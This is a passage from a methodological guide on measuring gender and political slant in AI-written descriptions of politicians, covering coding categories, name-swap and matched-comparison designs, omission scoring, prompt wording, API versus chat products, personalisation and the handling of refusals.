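| Appearance, neutral mention | Willingness to vote for the candidate | −0.58 |
| Appearance, praise | Willingness to vote for the candidate | −0.37 |
| Involvement in a scandal | Willingness to vote for the candidate | 0.23 |
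| Attacks by the candidate | Willingness to vote for the candidate | 0.67 |

Rohrbach and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data would be if there were a difference with how likely they would be if there were none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no gap. For "masculine" issues, the data were about 11 times as likely if men and women were treated alike. For communal traits and viability, the data were about 167 times as likely if there was a difference. The evidence on children was much weaker, at about two to one.

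The largest gap in the review, −1.01, was in willingness to vote for candidates after negative coverage. It comes from two experiments in a single publication, so it is a poor guide to the usual effect.

These gaps also do not measure how much harm the coverage did, because they compare women with men under the same coverage and do not show how either would have fared without it. Coverage that harms men and women equally still puts women at a disadvantage if they receive more of it, as with doubt raisers in letters.

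Most of the experiments took place in the United States, and it is unclear how far their results apply to real campaigns. The experiments also tested news coverage, and readers may trust a chatbot's description more or less than a newspaper's.

### What an evaluator can use

The most useful categories for model text are family, appearance, mentions of the person's sex, judgements of their chances of winning, policy issues and the five leadership traits. Each needs its own score. The experiments suggest paying particular attention to appearance, family and communal traits, because the same words can have worse consequences for women than for men.

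The research supports definite expectations for only some of these categories. It is reasonable to predict that a model will mention women's families and appearance more often than men's, and describe men's chances more favourably. There is some reason to expect more leadership words for men. For tone and stereotypical traits, the evaluation should test for a gap in either direction.

News coverage can also serve as a human baseline, but the published percentages shouldn't be compared directly with results from a model's texts. A newspaper article may mention a party leader only in passing, whereas a model's biography is about that person throughout and is much more likely to discuss leadership. An evaluator should instead apply the same codebook to news articles and model texts about the same politicians. If the articles discuss men's competence 1.5 times as often as women's, a similar ratio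 in the model's texts would suggest that the model is repeating the slant of the news, while a ratio of 3 would suggest that it is adding to it.

The categories can also be used to compare politicians from different regions or parties, but without the expected directions, which are based on stereotypes about women and men.

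## Choosing the people and the comparison

After choosing the categories to score, an evaluator decides whose descriptions to compare. An ideal test for gender slant would compare what a model writes about a female finance minister with what it would have written had she been a man with the same career. The second text does not exist, but researchers have four ways of approximating it.

| Design | What stays the same | What it can show | What it cannot show |
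|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people with swapped names | Every fact except the name or gender | Whether the name alone changes the text | How the model describes people it already has information about |
| A real source text with the name swapped | The article the model works from | Whether the model handles the same material differently | Whether the article was slanted to begin with |
| Matched pairs of real people | Office, country, period, party and prominence, as far as possible | Whether descriptions differ between people with similar careers | Whether the model or its sources caused the gap |
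| The model's text and a reference text about the same person | The person | Whether the model departs from the reference more for one group | Whether the reference is fair |

### Invented people with swapped names

The evaluator writes a fact sheet about a minister who does not exist and asks the model for two profiles, one of "Anna Keller" and one of "Martin Keller". The sheet should contain more than a short profile can hold, so that the model has to leave something out. After repeating this with many fact sheets, the evaluator calculates

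effect of the name = average of (Y_woman − Y_man)

where Y is a profile's score, such as effort words per 1,000 words, and each subtraction uses two profiles from the same sheet. Both ministers have the same career, so a gap too large for chance must come from the name.

This changes a signal of gender rather than anyone's gender, which avoids an old difficulty. Statisticians say there is "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can change a person's sex or race while leaving the rest of their life as it was. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying how others perceive such traits instead. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treated race as a set of separable elements and suggested measuring the effect of a single racial cue. A third response, which *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*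 attributes to Kohler-Hausmann, is that this kind of causal method does not suit discrimination at all. That objection is weaker for a language model, because its only information about a person's gender comes from names, pronouns and other words.

However, many names suggest an age, a social class or a country as well as a gender. "Ethel", for example, suggests an older woman. An evaluator who compares one woman's name with one man's may therefore be measuring the effect of age rather than gender. It is safer to use several names for each group, drawn from the same period and about equally common.

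The main weakness of using an invented minister is that the fact sheet is the model's only source about them. A model might follow a fact sheet closely but write very differently about a real minister when it draws on its training data. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, describe this as a trade-off between control and realism. They put real politicians' names into invented sentences that contain no facts specific to anyone. That works when the model only has to label a sentence, but a biography without personal facts would have almost nothing in it.

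### A real source text with the name swapped

Giving the model a real article to summarise makes the task more realistic. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, took 683 news articles and made 20 versions of each, changing first names, pronouns and titles so that the people in them read as men or women. They then had seven models summarise the altered articles, including three versions of the chat model Llama 2 and older programs built for summarising.

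Steen and Markert's main score compares the odds that a summary mentions a man from a set of articles with the odds that it mentions a woman from the same set. Zero means equal odds, and the seven models scored between 0.00 and 0.04. A result this close to zero could also mean that the test was too weak to find anything. To check, Steen and Markert told one model to focus on the women in the text, and its score rose from 0.04 to 0.71. Any evaluation that finds no slant should include a check like this.

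Summaries could mention women and men equally often and still describe them differently. Those from one of the older programs contained "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, typically when a woman was appointed to a powerful post. "First man" appeared once and "first male" never. Nothing in the articles justified the difference, because the researchers had assigned the genders themselves.

Zhou and Tan applied the same idea to real politicians, replacing Donald Trump's name with Joe Biden's in news articles from 2020 and 2021, and vice versa. The three models that wrote their own sentences named Trump less often than other presidents in the same articles.

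The summaries differed most when the politician was the main subject. For example, changing Trump's name to Biden's tended to alter summaries of articles about impeachment more than summaries of articles about the coronavirus. A biography is entirely about one person, so the differences may be larger there than in ordinary news. Most of the models also tended to call Biden "Vice President", even in summaries of articles from 2021, when he was president, probably because they had been trained to summarise on news from 2007 to 2015.

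These results are now mainly of historical interest because the four models date from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT. The paper also reports the direction and statistical significance of each difference but not its size. With more than 80,000 articles in each set, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Zhou and Tan rejected the interpretation that the summaries were "anti-Trump".

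### Why real people are the hard case

Swapping famous names can also make an article false. This happens with the impeachment articles, because the House of Representatives impeached Trump but not Biden. If a model then writes a vaguer summary, it may be reacting to a contradiction between the article and its training data rather than showing a preference for either man.

Steen and Markert changed first names but kept surnames, and they also saw signs of such contradictions. Models sometimes put the original name back. Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon were among the people who most often appeared in the summaries but not in the altered articles.

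Swapping between men and women is harder still. Zhou and Tan point out that it requires finding every pronoun that refers to the politician. Some facts also have no equivalent, so an article that calls Angela Merkel Germany's first female chancellor would lose one of the best-known facts about her if it were rewritten about a man. Turning her into "Andreas Merkel" creates a fictional person whose career the model can easily link to the real Merkel.

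No one can observe how Merkel's career would have gone if she had been a man. Rivals, journalists and voters might have treated her differently, and the record would have changed. Name swaps therefore work best for people the model has no information about, such as those in social care records, and for passages that don't identify anyone. For well-known politicians, the evaluator has to compare different people.

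### Matching real people

Comparing people without matching them can suggest where to look, but any difference it finds has too many possible explanations. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) recorded which adjectives and verbs language models predicted next to the names of about 250,000 politicians from most countries. In English, words such as "lovely" and "hysterical" were associated with women, and political labels such as "fascist" and "bolshevik" with men. The data included about four men for every woman. The association with "bolshevik" may be weak evidence of how models treat men, since most politicians of the Bolshevik era were male.

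Matching narrows the possibilities by pairing each woman with a man whose career was similar.

| Match on | How | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Same post, and same ministry for ministers | A health minister's biography will mention care more than a defence minister's |
| Country | Same country, or similar size, wealth and political system | Countries differ in press, language and powers of office |
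| Term | Overlapping years and similar length | A recession or a pandemic changes what there is to report |
| Party | Same party, or similar ideology and position in government | Parties differ in policies and in how the press treats them |
| Prominence | Similar numbers of news articles or encyclopedia page views | Models have more material about famous people |

A study cannot match people on the attribute it is comparing. For example, a comparison of left-wing and right-wing leaders cannot match them on party, and a comparison of regions cannot match people on country.

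Perfect matches are rare. Helmut Kohl led the same party as Merkel and was also chancellor for 16 years, but he governed during German reunification and she during the euro crisis. David Cameron was in office at the same time as Merkel, but in another country and for only six years. Evaluators therefore judge how well the groups match overall. Park, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, paired 1,340 people with others who had similar characteristics and drew no conclusions from any single pair.

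With thousands of people, a program has to do the pairing. Field and colleagues matched people by the categories that Wikipedia editors assign to each page. They gave rare categories more weight, because two people who are both "American short story writers" have more in common than two who are both "Living people". They dropped any pair that shared fewer than two categories.

They then checked the balance between the groups with the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the women in a sample served 4.2 years on average and the men 5.0, with a standard deviation of 3.2 years. The standardised mean difference is 0.8 / 3.2 = 0.25. Researchers commonly accept values up to 0.1 or, less strictly, 0.25, so this sample would only just meet the looser limit.

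Field and colleagues also ran their matching method on groups where they expected no bias, such as everyone in one narrow category. Biographies of American football players from Pennsylvania, for example, should not differ much from those of players from New York. An evaluator can similarly match male politicians with other male politicians, and if a gap appears, the method is producing it.

Matching excludes people who have no counterpart, so the result applies only to the kinds of politicians that both groups contain. If a country has had one female prime minister and no man with a similar career, this design provides little evidence about slant in what models write about her.

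### When bias has already shaped the match

Rank is the most obvious thing to match on but also the riskiest. If parties are slower to promote women, rank is partly a result of bias. A sample of ministers also leaves out the women who should have become ministers.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) analyse the same problem in criminal justice in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. Prosecutors decide whether to charge people whom the police have already arrested. If the police discriminate, race has affected who is in the sample, and some researchers have argued that this ruins any estimate of discrimination. Gaebler and colleagues reply that arrest and charging are separate decisions. The prosecutor learns the person's race after the arrest, so a researcher can still estimate discrimination in charging, though not in arrests.

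A politician's career also comes before the model's description, so matching on rank is reasonable if the question is whether the model describes male and female ministers of equal rank differently. Matching can't show whether women had an equal chance of reaching that rank, and evaluators should not claim that it does.

The argument holds only if the researcher accounts for everything that influenced the prosecutor and differed by race. If prosecutors read witness statements that the researcher never saw, and these were more common in white people's cases, the estimate will be wrong. For politicians, the equivalent would be achievements that appear in the model's training data but not in the evaluator's list of matching variables.

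Some evidence suggests that rank hides such achievements. *The Jackie (and Jill) Robinson Effect* (Anzia and Berry, 2011) found that women in the US Congress sponsored more bills than men and secured about 9 per cent more money for their districts from discretionary federal programmes. The paper proposes that women found it harder to get elected, so those who succeeded were more able or more ambitious on average. Consistent with this explanation, the University of Chicago's *Women in Congress outperform men on some measures, Harris School study finds* reports that the advantage was larger in conservative districts, where women may have faced more bias, and absent among widows who took over their husbands' seats.

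This research measured spending from 1984 to 2004 in one country, so it doesn't prove that female ministers elsewhere have stronger records. But it shows how equal wording can hide slant. If a woman has achieved more than the man she is matched with and the model calls both "effective", the gap is zero even though the description undersells her.

Matching on prominence carries a similar risk. Where newspapers cover women less, a woman with as many news mentions as a man may have had the more notable career. As a precaution, the evaluator can run the analysis with and without rank and prominence, and should also collect direct measures of each person's record, such as laws passed or elections won.

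### Subtracting the gap in a reference text

Matched pairs can reveal a gap, but they don't show where it came from. For that, the evaluator needs a reference text about each person and has to score it in the same way as the model's text. Suppose the category is mentions of family per 1,000 words:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model texts | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Reference texts | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
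| Difference | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The raw gap is 2.3 mentions. The reference texts already contain a gap of 1.0, so the model adds the remaining 1.3:

(5.5 − 3.2) − (4.0 − 3.0) = 1.3

The subtraction is useful because it compares two kinds of text about the same person. If more of the women had campaigned on family policy, the count should rise in both kinds of text, and most of that effect should cancel out.

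Subtracting the reference gap from the model's gap assumes that the two would be equal if the model added no slant. That assumption fails if the model writes less about private life than the reference texts do. If the model's figures were 2.0 for women and 1.5 for men, the calculation would give 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. This suggests that the model reduced the slant, even though both kinds of text mention family a third more often for women. Evaluators should therefore report ratios as well. In the original example, the ratio rises from 1.33 in the reference texts to 1.72 in the model's, so both calculations indicate that the model increased the slant.

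We can attribute the extra 1.3 mentions to the model only if the reference was the only source it received. If the model wrote from memory or searched the web, it may have copied them from newspapers that the evaluator didn't include.

The choice of reference can change how slanted a model's writing appears. Park and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles about the same people in different languages. The Russian article on the activist Cleve Jones described his shock at the AIDS epidemic, and the threats and violence he faced after saying on television that he had HIV. The English article mentioned neither and concentrated on projects such as the AIDS Memorial Quilt. A model's biography that is faithful to one article could therefore look slanted when compared with the other. Even within English Wikipedia, Field and colleagues found that articles about women averaged 669 words, while those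 about matched men averaged 792. The calculation is worth repeating with a second reference, such as official parliamentary biographies.

### Scoring what the text leaves out

Omissions are hard to score because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, put it, missing information leaves nothing in the output to inspect. The evaluator has to start from the source:

1. Break the source into atomic facts, which are statements that each make one checkable claim.
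2. Sort the facts into types, before looking at the model's text.
3. Check which facts the model's text states or clearly implies.
4. Compare the share that survives, type by type, between the groups.

The two invented finance ministers show why the types matter. Their records share ten facts that a description could have used.

| Type of fact | In the record | In his description | In hers |
|---|---|---|---|
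| Results: deficit, exports, pension reform | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise and resolve: doctorate, decisiveness, union protests | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Effort, relationships and family: hard work, getting on with colleagues, union talks, children | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All facts | 10 | 6 | 7 |

The model left out everything about her expertise and resolve, but her description still covers more of the record than his. Judged by a single coverage score, the model would seem to have treated her slightly better.

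Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, used a similar method on a large scale. They studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, giving each model a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on the same event. The benchmark has 1,907 questions and about 71,400 atomic facts. Around 5,200 of these appeared in only one outlet's account and were labelled as likely to sway readers. The researchers then calculated three scores for each answer:

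- coverage, the share of the other, neutral facts that the answer includes
- bias ratio, the number of swaying facts divided by all the facts in the answer
- selective bias, the share of each side's swaying facts that the answer repeats

A model can have a low bias ratio and still repeat many of the swaying facts. Llama 2 had the lowest ratio of the five models in the main test, at 0.076, but repeated between 55 and 60 per cent of each side's swaying facts. Lai and colleagues attribute the low ratio to answers with fewer facts, but this is doubtful because Llama 2 wrote the longest answers of the eight models whose length they report. A ratio can also fall because an answer contains more neutral material. The share of facts a model repeats is easier to interpret, as long as the evaluator also reports the length of the text.

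Checking whether a fact was kept is more reliable than judging whether it is slanted. When two people decided whether facts from different articles matched, they agreed 83.5 per cent of the time (kappa 0.67), and a program matched the human consensus about as often. Five people agreed only moderately on whether a fact might sway readers, scoring 0.46 on a measure related to kappa. Sorting facts by topic, as in the ministers' table, avoids some of the difficulty of judging slant.

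Matching still requires judgement. The Russian Wikipedia article on the novelist Hugh Walpole says Somerset Maugham portrayed him as a talentless careerist. The English article says many readers believed one of Maugham's characters was based on Walpole. A lenient coder would count these as the same fact and miss the difference in framing.

Karkehabadi and colleagues propose an automatic alternative that changes one fact in the source, keeps the summary fixed and measures the change in the probability a model assigns to that summary. A large change suggests that the summary depends on the fact. The score also changes with wording, so it is better for finding possible omissions than for counting them.

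### What the target should be

None of these designs determines what the model ought to write. The three main possible standards are equal wording for both groups, fidelity to each person's record, and a gap between the groups no larger than the one in the sources.

Equal wording is the simplest target to test, and nobody has to decide which source is fair. It also stops a model from passing on old stereotypes. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political news summaries, includes a version of it in the instructions to an LLM judge: "fair coverage of all political parties and viewpoints". Equal wording is the right target when two fact sheets differ only in the name, because nothing else could justify a difference in wording.

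A target of equal numbers of male and female words can penalise accuracy when the text is about real people. Steen and Markert showed this with simple programs that picked sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles, in which 62 per cent of the gendered words were male. A program that chose sentences at random scored 0.15 against that target, where zero is perfect. A program designed to be sexist, which favoured men in sports stories and women in family stories, scored 0.02 because its two biases nearly cancelled out.

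Steen and Markert prefer a different standard, under which a summary should be faithful to its source and not amplify its bias. This matches what most people expect of a summary, and it counts only the bias the model adds. Measured against the articles' own proportions, the random program's score fell to 0.02 and the sexist one's rose to 0.10. But a third program, which ignored gender and took more sentences from sports stories than from family stories, scored 0.14. So a comparison with the sources can still mistake a difference in subject matter for gender bias unless the people are also matched.

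The stronger objection is that this standard accepts whatever slant the sources contain. A model that repeats a newspaper's stereotypes to millions of readers would pass. Models may also be able to write summaries that are less slanted than their sources, as *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports for news.

Fidelity to the record is closest to what a reader wants from a biography. It allows for real differences between careers and treats inherited slant as a fault. Its weakness is that many different selections of facts are faithful to the same record, including both descriptions of the finance ministers. Compiling the record also involves framing, because someone has to decide which facts belong in it.

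One way to make fidelity testable is to require it equally for every group. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) does this for political debates, asking that summaries represent speakers with equal accuracy whatever their party, language or place in the speaking order. Biographies should likewise keep the same share of comparable facts about women as about men. The ministers' descriptions would fail this test because they keep all the facts about his expertise and resolve and none about hers.

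How to read the family figures depends on the choice of target. A model that reproduced the reference rates of 4.0 and 3.0 would add no slant to its sources, but it would still not treat women and men equally. Whether it was faithful to the record would depend on how much the women and men in the sample had emphasized their families in public. Evaluators should choose the target before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that makes the model look better or worse.

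## Obtaining the text: prompts, products and repeated sampling

After choosing the politicians and the comparison, the evaluator has a model write about them. The gap between two groups can depend on what the evaluator asks for, how they word the request, whether they send it through a chatbot or code, and even the date.

### The writing task

| Task | What it brings out | What it can hide or create |
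|---|---|---|
| Short biography | Choice and order of facts | Contains few trait words, so a gap in them may not show |
| Introduction for a speaker | Praise, especially ability and standout words | Hides doubt raisers, because the occasion calls for compliments |
| Summary of a supplied article | What the model adds to a known source | Hides slant in what the model learned about the person in training |
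| Recommendation letter | Effort words, ability words and doubt raisers | May imitate the conventions of human letters or invent achievements |
| Comparison of two candidates | The qualities the model uses to tell them apart | Creates contrasts that two separate texts would not contain |

A biography is the best main task because it is closest to what someone looking up a politician would ask for. But one task can't represent all of them. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, had seven models write bedtime stories, sketches of imaginary customers and exercises for English learners, all about people in 40 occupations, and measured how often the person was a man or a woman. The least biased model in one task was often not the least biased in another. These were older models, and the study counted the sex of invented characters rather than measuring how the text portrayed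 them, but the finding is still a good reason to use at least two tasks and report the results separately.

### Why a rating question is not enough

Numerical ratings can miss framing slant, though they take less work to collect and compare than written text. A model asked "How competent is this minister, from 1 to 10?" may give two ministers the same rating but still call one "decisive" and leave out the other's doctorate when it writes about them. The question also makes the judgement explicit, and developers may have trained the model to be careful with such questions.

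Models give different results when asked directly than when writing. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared the two in eight models for 22 roles. The models associated the roles with men 44 per cent of the time when asked directly, but 66 per cent when generating text for the media. For cooks, the figure rose from 16 to 79 per cent.

Short tests are also a poor way to choose between models. Lum and colleagues used three such tests, including one that asked whom "he" or "she" referred to in a sentence. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased in every short test but in only two of nine comparisons based on longer writing, no better than choosing at random. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, likewise found that multiple-choice questions and story writing gave inconsistent results.

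Political measurements have the same problem. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire, and their answers agreed more with left-wing politicians than with right-wing ones. When nine leading models voted on 48 real referendums, their votes did not show this lean. Two of them voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

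Forcing a model to choose can produce even more lopsided results. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports a test by the research studio Convovo, which told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US races and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. The test shows which way each model leans when it has to pick, but not how it would describe the candidates to someone who hadn't asked it to choose.

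*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) uses a better design. The researchers first asked a model to describe a political figure, without saying why. Then, in a new conversation, they had the model rate how positive or negative that description was. They also checked the description against Wikipedia's summary, in case the model had confused the person with someone else. An evaluator can keep the first step and score the text for framing as well as tone.

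### The wording of the prompt

A suitable prompt might be "Write a 150-word biography of [name], finance minister of [country]." Adding "inspiring" or "controversial" to the prompt would supply part of the frame. Mentioning gender bias would reveal the purpose of the test, which can also change the result. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) compares this effect to psychology experiments in which participants respond to what they think the researcher wants.

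Instructions can make a model write differently about two people even when the facts about them are the same. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, wrote four pairs of biographies of invented students, each pair identical except for the name and pronouns. The model Llama 3.3 then wrote career plans for the students under two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's request). The biased prompt steered men towards stereotypically male jobs and women towards stereotypically female ones. A program labelled each sentence as agentic or communal, and the table shows the average agentic share over 400 essays per cell.

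| System prompt | Essays about men | Essays about women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 |
| Biased | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 |

The gap under the neutral prompt was small enough to be due to chance. The biased prompt halved the agentic share for women and left the men's almost unchanged. Some of this may come from the jobs, since a plan to become a nurse usually includes more about caring.

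However, the "neutral" prompt told the model to rely on the student's experience and skills and to avoid gender stereotypes. The result shows that a model can treat men and women alike when told to, but not that it does so after an ordinary request. An evaluator should also test a prompt without these instructions.

The slant also carried over into people's own writing. When 123 university students wrote career plans, the agentic gap was 0.117 without AI help, 0.032 with the neutrally prompted model and 0.242 with the biased one. A journalist who edits a model's draft may therefore keep some of its slant.

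Ordinary users can steer a model without meaning to. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models about political issues and changed only contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs for models with publicly available weights and 4.2 per cent for closed ones. Questions with a loaded premise shifted answers by 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for the terms. The study was about issues rather than people, but it is a reason to identify politicians only by name, office and country. Using the same set of plain wordings for every politician also keeps the result from depending on one phrase.

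### Language, length and web search

The language of the prompt can determine whether the model answers at all. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites research by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 per cent of Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin but only 19 per cent of English ones. Testing only in English would not show how the model responds to Russian readers. But if an evaluator asks about each politician only in that politician's own language, a difference between languages can look like a difference between regions, so it is better to ask about every politician in every language. In languages with grammatical gender, a prompt can reveal a politician's sex, as the German "Ministerin" does, and a word list needs every gendered form of an adjective.

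A short length limit forces the model to choose among facts, which makes omissions easier to see, but it leaves little room for trait words. A long limit does the opposite. The evaluator should state the limit in the prompt rather than cut the answer off. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) stopped each answer after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) in their study of the 2024 US election, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*. Many answers from models with web access began by restating the question and were cut off before answering it, which made the answers look more alike than they were.

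Without web search, a description depends on what the model learned in training and may be out of date. Kamala Harris became the Democratic nominee in August 2024, but in September one offline model in Cen and colleagues' study still wrote that nobody had confirmed the nominees. With web search, slant can also come from the pages the model finds. In the Convovo test, Grok's search results included posts from the social network X in 41 per cent of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent. Running the evaluation with and without search shows how much the gap changes, and saving the pages the model cites lets researchers check whether they contain the same slant.

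### Developer interface or finished product

Most evaluators send their prompts by code through a developer interface (API), which is fast and lets them control the settings. Most readers of AI-written text, however, use a product such as ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that a chat product can add filters and hidden instructions, which may greatly change the output.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat products. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Repeated answers to the same question were also more consistent through the API, with 96.9 per cent agreement on whether the answer was correct, compared with 94.8 per cent in the chat products.

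The route even reversed the ranking of two models on a test of social bias. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 against 91.5 per cent) but worse in ChatGPT (90.8 against 93.9). Wang and colleagues added approximate copies of the products' hidden instructions to the API requests, but this did not close the accuracy gap. They could not confirm that both routes used exactly the same model, so a difference in models may explain part of the gap.

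These tests mostly had short, fixed answers, so they don't show how much biographies would differ. Their controls are still worth copying. The researchers opened a new chat for every question, turned off memory and, where possible, web search, and asked each question five times. They also sent each question by both routes within seconds, so that a model update could not affect only one of them.

As a compromise, an evaluator can collect the main sample through the API and repeat a smaller part of it in the chat product. If the results differ, the evaluator should not present the API result as what the public sees.

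### Personalisation and the Princeton audit

Two people can ask ChatGPT the same question and get different answers because its memory draws on their earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a field audit by researchers at Princeton University, provides evidence on how this affects political answers.

The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections. Participants reported their party, ideology and voting plans, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension asked each question four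 times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off.

Two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). They were shown all four answers together in random order and were not told which ones were written using memory. Ratings from models need to be checked against human ratings.

The repeated answers were essential because an answer with memory and an answer without it would often differ in slant even if memory had no effect. Suppose that the two answers with memory score +1 and +2, and the two without it score −1 and 0:

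| Comparison | Gaps between answers | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with memory, one without | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 2 |
| Two answers in the same setting | 1, 1 | 1 |

Ordinary variation accounts for a gap of 1, so the estimated effect of memory is 2 − 1 = 1. With only one answer per setting, the researchers would have seen a gap of 1, 2 or 3 and could not have told how much of it came from memory.

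In the real data, answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two answers without memory differed from each other. Because this figure doesn't show the direction of the difference, the researchers also tested whether memory moved answers towards the user's own party, and found an average shift of 0.10 standard deviations. Random variation should average out in this test, because it would push answers towards either party equally often.

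The slant was mostly in what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for, both with memory on. The contrast with the Convovo test shows how much a forced choice can exaggerate what users normally see, although the two studies also used different models and routes. Answers with memory on were also 3 per cent shorter than those without it and cited government websites slightly less often (Tameez, 2026, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*).

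The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The participants came from five states with competitive races and were willing to install an extension. Even with memory off, the model can often see the user's name and approximate location, so the audit may understate how much answers depend on the user.

An average shift of 0.1 standard deviations is small, but it matters for the design of an evaluation. If a model describes a minister more favourably to her supporters and less favourably to her opponents, the two effects could cancel out in an average. Evaluators can use fresh accounts with memory off to measure the model's default description, but they need real users or test accounts with different political histories to find out what different readers receive.

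### Repeats, model versions and dates

Answers to the same prompt also vary outside personalised products. Cen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. The answers still varied from day to day, even from models without web access. Evaluators therefore need to repeat prompts even at a temperature of zero. The number of repeats they need depends on how much the scores vary and how small a gap they want to detect.

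Models can also change during a study. Cen and colleagues asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024, collecting 16 million answers (Kulp, 2025). The answers shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. A known update explained the October shift in GPT-4o, but the researchers could not explain the other two. The 3 September shift affected models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a change in the researchers' own system may have caused it.

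Some of the questions took the form "Which candidate is most [trait]?" A smaller model scored how strongly each answer pointed to Joe Biden, Harris or Donald Trump, and the researchers rescaled the three scores to add up to 100. They compared the two weeks up to Harris's nomination on 5 August with the following three months. Biden's share fell for every trait except "incompetent". The table shows some of the traits for which most of the share he lost went to one candidate.

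| Who gained most of Biden's lost share | Traits |
|---|---|
| Harris | "charismatic", "compassionate", "diplomatic", "likable", "strategic", "weak" |
| Trump | "competent", "decisive", "qualified", "tenacious", "trustworthy" |

Two candidates who differ in party, record and much else are not enough to establish that a gender stereotype explains why compassion went to the woman and competence to the man. The scores had to add up to 100, so when Biden's fell, someone else's had to rise. Harris's score rose for "honest" but fell for "ethical", which suggests that results for single words are unreliable. Cen and colleagues say that the comparison does not show what the nomination caused. Eight of the 11 models in it could not search the web, so any change in their answers must have come from something other than news found online.

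The safest approach is to use a fixed, dated version of the model where the developer offers one and to request the descriptions of both groups in random order over the same days. If all the men's biographies came before an update and all the women's after it, the update could create a gap. For every text, the evaluator should save:

- the model's exact name and version, and whether the text came from the API or a product
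- the date and time
- the full prompt, including any system prompt
- the language, length limit, temperature, and memory and search settings
- the complete, unedited answer and any sources it cites

### Refusals and very short answers

A model may decline to describe someone or write only a sentence. Dropping these answers can hide a difference between groups. Suppose an evaluator requests 100 descriptions of men and 100 of women:

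| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions | 95 | 70 |
| Full descriptions that mention decisiveness | 38 (40%) | 28 (40%) |
| Share of all requests that produce such a description | 38% | 28% |

Full descriptions mention decisiveness equally often for men and women, but a reader who asks about a man is more likely to receive a description that mentions it. The evaluator should report both the percentage among full descriptions, which measures framing, and the percentage among all requests, which also reflects uneven attention.

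Refusals can also depend on who is asking. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, randomly varying the political views that the simulated user expressed, and scored separately whether a system took a position and what that position was. On abortion, Claude took a position in 35 per cent of conversations with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Averaging only the positions that the systems expressed would miss both patterns.

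Models refuse more often on some traits than on others. In the 2024 election study, more than 40 per cent of the score for every trait went to "other" or "unsure", which the researchers used as an approximate refusal rate. The rate was higher for "weak", "incompetent" and "ethical" than for "tenacious" or "popular", so the candidates' scores for the first three traits are based on a smaller share of the answers.

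Evaluators should retry a request after a connection error but not after a refusal, since repeating it until the model complies would remove the refusal from the data. They also need to decide in advance the length below which an answer counts as very short. The length of the reference text can help show whether a one-sentence biography reflects a lack of information about the person.

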